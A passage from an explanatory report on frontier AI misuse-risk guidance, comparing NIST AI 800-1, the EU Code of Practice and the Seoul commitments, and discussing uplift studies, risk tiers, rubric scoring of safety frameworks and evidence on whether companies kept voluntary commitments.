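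In the second draft, the Institute moved partway towards their position. It dropped the practice of setting a level of unacceptable risk and advised developers to match safeguards to capabilities, but it did not recommend a fixed capability threshold. Our developer could therefore see that 3 attacks had succeeded before deciding how many successful attacks were acceptable.

Schuett and colleagues also asked the Institute to recommend safety cases for the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already use them. An early safety case for AI could argue that any model below certain capability thresholds poses an acceptable risk, and that the new model is below them. The second draft calls for much of the necessary evidence, but doesn't include a practice for combining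 it into one argument. A developer could therefore keep good records of every step without ever explaining why they show that the risk is acceptable.

They also found the definition of a dual-use foundation model unclear. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with the size and kind of training it describes, but it was hard to tell which performed well enough at dangerous tasks to qualify. They suggested that the Institute specify some models likely to qualify, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and expect more of the developers of those models. The second draft kept the definition and added no computing threshold.

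METR commented on elicitation, and the advice on it later became stronger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on biosecurity, the subject of one of the new appendices. These changes are consistent with the comments, but the Institute had other reasons to make them and many other commenters to consider.

The Center for Democracy and Technology raised concerns about civil liberties. The second draft still leaves a conflict between safety and privacy, because developers can hardly detect misuse without examining how people use a model. The Institute advises developers to protect users' privacy and suggests starting with automated scans, so that staff read fewer conversations. Access rules can also exclude legitimate users, since requiring proof of institutional affiliation may shut out independent biologists as well as terrorists.

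The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, raised industry's concerns. Several features of the second draft should suit companies, including its emphasis on marginal risk, its advice for others in the supply chain, and the freedom it gives developers to decide what is "appropriate and proportionate". That freedom is sensible for a small developer with a harmless model, but harder to defend for a company at the frontier, which can use the same words to justify doing less.

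### The draft's status and NIST's later guidance

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-1. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025. Developers can still use the draft, but it has less authority than final guidance, and the executive order that called for it is no longer in force.

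NIST's later work has focused on how to evaluate AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Institute's successor, drafted NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that software can run and score. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Such guidance could improve the less resource-intensive tests at the start of the measurement stage.

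NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, deals with the statistics of test results. NIST applied a generalised linear mixed model to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This helps a developer judge whether a two-point gain on a benchmark reflects a real improvement or chance.

In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment with several events, like a decathlon. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is probably the draft NIST AI 200-2, on which NIST (2026) sought comments from experienced evaluators and from people who use their reports, such as procurement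 specialists.

These documents may help developers produce better measurements, but they do not replace NIST AI 800-1, which also covers who might misuse a model, how to protect it and when to release it.

### Why uplift is hard to measure

The Institute considers uplift studies generally more reliable evidence of real-world capabilities than expert opinions of a model's answers, because uplift studies measure what people can accomplish with the model's help. For biological risks, laboratory studies are the most thorough kind of uplift study, but also the most expensive. One such study shows that even a careful experiment may settle little.

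*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

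The primary outcome was completing the core of this work. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that difference was not quite significant either.

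After the trial, the researchers also combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly have made success anything from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

The primary result is just as uncertain. A rough calculation from the number of successes gives a 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate, from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's rate. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out an increase that would matter if many people tried.

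A much larger trial would narrow the interval. If 5% of people succeeded without AI and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in the trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Institute advises making studies large enough to rule out effects that would cause concern, but this can be very expensive when success is rare.

The average may also be the wrong measure. A biological attack needs only one capable person or group, so the Institute suggests paying particular attention to the participants who do best. But with four successes in one group and five in the other, a single unusually talented participant could change the comparison considerably.

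Based on this trial, a developer that restricts a model only after finding a significant increase in risk would see no reason to restrict these models, but one that requires evidence against a doubling would not have enough to release them without safeguards. The Institute's advice for chemical and biological tests supports the second, more cautious approach, because it recommends minimising false reassurance and erring on the side of caution when results conflict.

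The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. They may give better laboratory advice, and novices may have become better at using it. The paper came out about six months after the trial ended, so a developer that commissioned such a study for each new model might still release the next one before seeing the results.

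## How guidance on misuse is compared and assessed

When people ask whether one set of guidance on misuse is stronger than another, they may mean any of four things:

- which risks and developers the text covers
- how specific its instructions are
- whether anyone can check that a developer followed them
- whether following them reduces harm

Guidance can do well on one criterion and badly on another. An instruction to "manage all serious risks appropriately" covers everything, but is too vague for anyone to show that a developer had broken it. An instruction to run one named biology benchmark before each release and publish the score covers very little, but anyone can check it. It might also do nothing to reduce harm, for example if every new model gets full marks.

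Harm is the hardest of the four to study because the worst kinds are rare. Suppose a disaster caused by misuse has a 1% chance of happening each year, and good guidance would halve that. The chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years would be about 90% without the guidance (0.99^10) and 95% with it (0.995^10). Ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the guidance had worked. Most studies instead measure coverage, detail or compliance, and readers have to judge what the results imply about harm.

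### Three texts side by side

The table compares NIST AI 800-1, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments on misuse. It leaves out loss of control, which the Code also covers.

| | NIST AI 800-1 | The EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary draft guidance | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary pledge with no penalties |
| Misuse risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; child sexual abuse material; intimate images made without consent | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | None; refers to severe risks |
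| Baseline | Marginal risk compared with existing tools | Acceptance criteria that the developer sets and justifies | Thresholds for intolerable risk that the developer sets |
| Release rule | If the risk is not under control, determine whether to modify or delay the release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
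| Outside evaluation | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | External red-teaming; other outside evaluations considered as appropriate |
| Access | At least as much information as an attacker would have | Adequate access, information, time and computing budget | Not specified |
| Safe harbour | Promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts | No retaliation against independent external evaluators who meet five conditions | Encouragement to report flaws, but no promise of protection |
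| Publication | Regular public transparency reports | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public safety framework and account of its use, with exceptions for sensitive details |

All three texts are voluntary, but only the Code gives companies a way to show that they comply with a binding law. An updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that developers can rely on a code of practice only until the EU publishes harmonised technical standards.

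### Risk tiers and the acceptance rule

Commitment 4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, requires signatories to set out how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk the Code names, they must define "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For other systemic risks, signatories can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

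A signatory must also describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The hypothetical developer in the previous section had a model that completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks on a company network. Suppose this developer has signed the Code and defined two tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches Tier 1 if it completes any of the simulated attacks, and Tier 2 if it completes at least half. Tier 1 requires a classifier that screens requests, and Tier 2 requires restricting sales to vetted customers. The model's raw score puts it in Tier 1.

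The developer must then apply a safety margin that accounts for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and ways around the safeguards. For example, a model that succeeds half the time would complete 3 or fewer of 10 independent runs about 17% of the time, so this model might belong in Tier 2. The developer could do more runs to find out, or treat the model as Tier 2 to be safe. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

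A risk that reaches a tier isn't automatically unacceptable, because the developer also considers its safeguards. It must judge each risk separately and all of them together. Under Measure 4.2, it can continue developing the model, use it internally or release it only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary.

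This rule's main weakness is that developers define their own tiers. Our developer could raise the threshold for Tier 2 from 50% to 70% shortly before a release. The AI Office would find out, because signatories must give it unredacted access to each update of their safety framework and explain how and why they changed it. But the change wouldn't need the Office's approval. To challenge it, the Office would have to argue that the new tier was not "appropriate", which is difficult without an agreed threshold to compare it with.

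### Differences that would change a developer's decision

The release rule matters most when a developer has a risky model and a competitor is about to release a similar one. Under Practice 5.3 of NIST AI 800-1, the developer should determine whether to modify or delay its release, so it could arguably follow the practice by considering both options and rejecting them. Under the Code, it would have to make the risk acceptable before releasing the model. The Seoul commitments are worded nearly as strictly, but releasing the model anyway would harm only the developer's reputation.

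If the competitor's model is already on sale and is just as capable and easy to misuse, the marginal risk of the developer's model against that baseline is close to zero. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft then gives the developer little reason to hold its model back. Under the Code, the model would still be in Tier 1 or Tier 2, because tiers depend mainly on the model's own capabilities.

This contrast has limits, since signatories can add risk estimates to their tiers, and those estimates could take existing models into account. The Code also uses such a comparison in Commitment 6, which exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a criminal would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

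The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent, as examples of misuse, so a developer of an image-generating model who followed the draft would probably plan for both. The Code mentions such images only as examples to draw on when listing possible risks. But it requires every signatory to assess whether its model could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers, which isn't among the American examples.

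The Code also makes compliance easier to check, at least for the AI Office. A signatory's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The American draft leaves developers to decide who sees their records.

### Mapping documents onto a list

The simplest way to assess a company's policies is to check its documents for each practice on a recommended list. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked companies' statements against 42 practices proposed by the British government (described in Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*). Researchers can compare one official text with another in the same way, to help companies that have to follow several.

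Mapping a company's policy against a checklist is a good way to find omissions quickly, such as a failure to mention the theft of model weights. But a match may only show that the company wrote something on the subject. A ten-page security plan and the sentence "We take security seriously" could both count as matches.

A checklist also has the same gaps as the text it is based on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing standards do not yet adequately reflect the characteristics of AI agents, so a company could fully meet such a standard and still have no plan for the kind of accident that several developers had in 2026.

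Industry participation also makes it harder to interpret a mapping of companies' practices onto the EU Code. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this participation shaped the Code to a significant extent. If the drafters adopted what leading companies were already doing, a close match would not show that the companies had changed their practices.

### Scoring against a rubric

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a rubric to judge the quality of 12 developers' published safety frameworks, scoring each on 65 criteria. Each score comes with supporting quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, so readers who disagree with a score can see which part of the assessment they dispute.

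The criteria come from risk management standards in AI and in other dangerous or heavily regulated industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A low score therefore shows that a framework is far from those industries' practices. The company may not be behind its rivals, and it may be unable to adopt all those practices now.

The criteria are also weighted, and the weights can change a ranking. Suppose company A scores 80% for identifying risks and 20% for governance, while company B scores 40% and 70%. With equal weights, B ranks higher, with 55% to A's 50%. If identifying risks counts for 70% of the total, A ranks higher, with 62% to B's 49%. No choice of weights is neutral, so readers should look at the separate scores before relying on the total.

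Alaga and colleagues avoid weights in their rubric, which has seven criteria and 21 more detailed indicators. Two criteria concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and three concern whether the company is likely to follow it. The last two are transparency and scrutiny by third parties. Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. The paper's sample grades are only illustrative and don't assess any real company. Alaga and colleagues recognise that leaving out weights doesn't solve the problem of weighting, since the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

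Other ratings cover companies' practices as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, has a panel of experts grade companies in several areas. In its Summer 2026 edition, three leading developers all received a C+ for risk assessment, so that grade would not help a customer choose between them.

### When raters disagree

Suppose two people use the rubric by Alaga and colleagues to grade a company's safety framework for third-party scrutiny. The framework contains this promise: "A panel of outside experts will review this framework every year, and we will take its advice into account."

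One grader gives the framework a B, meaning that it mostly satisfies the criterion with only minor areas for improvement, because the company has promised regular reviews by outsiders, which is more than many companies do. The other gives it a D, meaning that it partially satisfies the criterion with major areas for improvement, because the company chooses the panel, can keep its advice secret and doesn't have to follow it. Both graders have read the promise and the rubric correctly, but they disagree about how much a review is worth when the company controls it.

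Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that scores may be inconsistent. One method they suggest is a Delphi study, in which participants grade a framework, discuss their reasons in a workshop and can then change their grades. The discussion would help if one rater had overlooked a sentence. It would help less if raters disagreed about values, and participants might defer to whoever argued most confidently.

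Yes-or-no questions seem more objective, but raters can still disagree about them, and identical totals can hide the disagreement. Suppose two raters each answer yes to 21 of 30 questions about a company, so both give it 70%. They agree on 24 answers, or 80%. If they had answered at random, each saying yes 70% of the time, they would still have agreed on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the questions. The usual correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Their agreement is thus only about halfway between chance and perfection, although their totals are the same. A study that reports only totals can't reveal this.

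### Why a good document may say little about conduct

Even if every rater agreed, the score would measure only the quality of the written framework, not whether the company follows it. A company that wrote an excellent framework but skipped half the tests in it would score higher than a competitor that tested every model thoroughly but published only two vague pages.

Alaga and colleagues ask how likely a company is to comply with its framework, but an outsider can only guess from the company's incentives and record. They also suggest having auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential information and key staff, which would give a much better answer. The Code requires signatories to assess their own adherence at least once a year, including any departures from their framework and the reasons for them. This could reveal problems to the company, but the assessors would work for the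 company.

### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on evidence that they kept eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red teams. They searched each company's own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave one point for each indicator the evidence supported.

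The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was only 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about 8 of the 48 available points across three indicators, and the other 11 companies earned none. Some of those 11 may have had good security but not disclosed it, since the details could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, so they may have had little to protect.

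A point can also be misleading. A company that hired a red team for two days and one that worked with five teams for six months could both get a point for external red-teaming. The researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company could improve its score just by describing what it already did.

Wang and colleagues sensibly respond to these difficulties by recommending that commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require evidence that the public can verify. A company might, for example, publish a report six months after making a commitment. The study is a better guide to how governments should write pledges than to which company is safest today, because its evidence predates the EU Code and every current frontier model.

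### What researchers have not settled

Some of these disagreements reflect gaps in the underlying science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., April 2026) divides such problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to put agreed ideas into practice.

Defining acceptable risk is a problem of the second type. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as our developer's two tiers. These thresholds don't measure harm directly.

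Developers also use their thresholds differently. Ziosi and colleagues report that some stop development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others strengthen safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the Code requires. Two companies can therefore both announce that a model is "below the threshold" and mean different things.

Comparisons of marginal risk have a similar problem. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. An outsider who sees the result without the baseline can't tell how much risk the model adds.

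There is also no accepted way to combine different risks, although Commitment 4 requires a judgment about the overall risk. If four independent disasters each had a 1% chance in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 3.9%. A developer could reasonably accept each risk alone but reject the total. The calculation is much harder when one risk is financial loss and another is damage to an election, because the two have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues find it especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

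They find little consensus about what outside evaluators should test, how to test it and who should see the results. They class how much access to give evaluators as a lack of consensus, but how to make evaluators independent as a failure of implementation. This seems right, because research might show how to give outsiders deep access securely, whereas researchers have already proposed several ways to protect evaluators' independence, and the difficulty is getting someone to pay for them or require them.

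Some commenters wanted NIST AI 800-1 to include safety cases, which are structured arguments that would require developers to explain their reasoning. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases could create a false sense of safety, because they can't rule out risks that nobody has identified. A rater who gave a company extra credit for having a safety case would also need to read the argument.

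### Has any framework changed what developers do?

The clearest change is that more companies now publish safety frameworks. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted four developers that had done so. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 frameworks. The Seoul commitments probably contributed, since companies that signed them promised to produce frameworks by February 2025. They can't explain all of the frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Legislation increasingly refers to such frameworks and may also have contributed to the later ones.

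It is harder to find cases where a company ran a test or delayed a release because a framework called for it. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher, and that the six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But these companies included some of the largest and best-known developers, which might have done more even without a pledge. The study didn't measure what companies did before they signed, so it can't show that signing changed anything.

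Outside criticism and testing have sometimes changed what a developer does. As described earlier, OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft paper, and it fixed two security flaws that a government institute had reported. However, neither change was clearly due to a framework.

A better study would compare companies before and after they signed a commitment, and include some that didn't sign. Suppose signatories of the EU Code gave outside evaluators an average of 5 days with a model before the Code was published and 15 days afterwards, while Meta, which hadn't signed, went from 5 to 12. The increase would be 10 days among signatories and 7 at Meta, so only the 3-day difference would be evidence of the Code's effect. That evidence would be weak, because Meta is a single company and may differ from the signatories in other ways.

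Independent researchers would struggle to do this study at present, because signatories have to tell only the AI Office what access evaluators have. The Office could do part of the study itself, or publish averages that don't identify any company.
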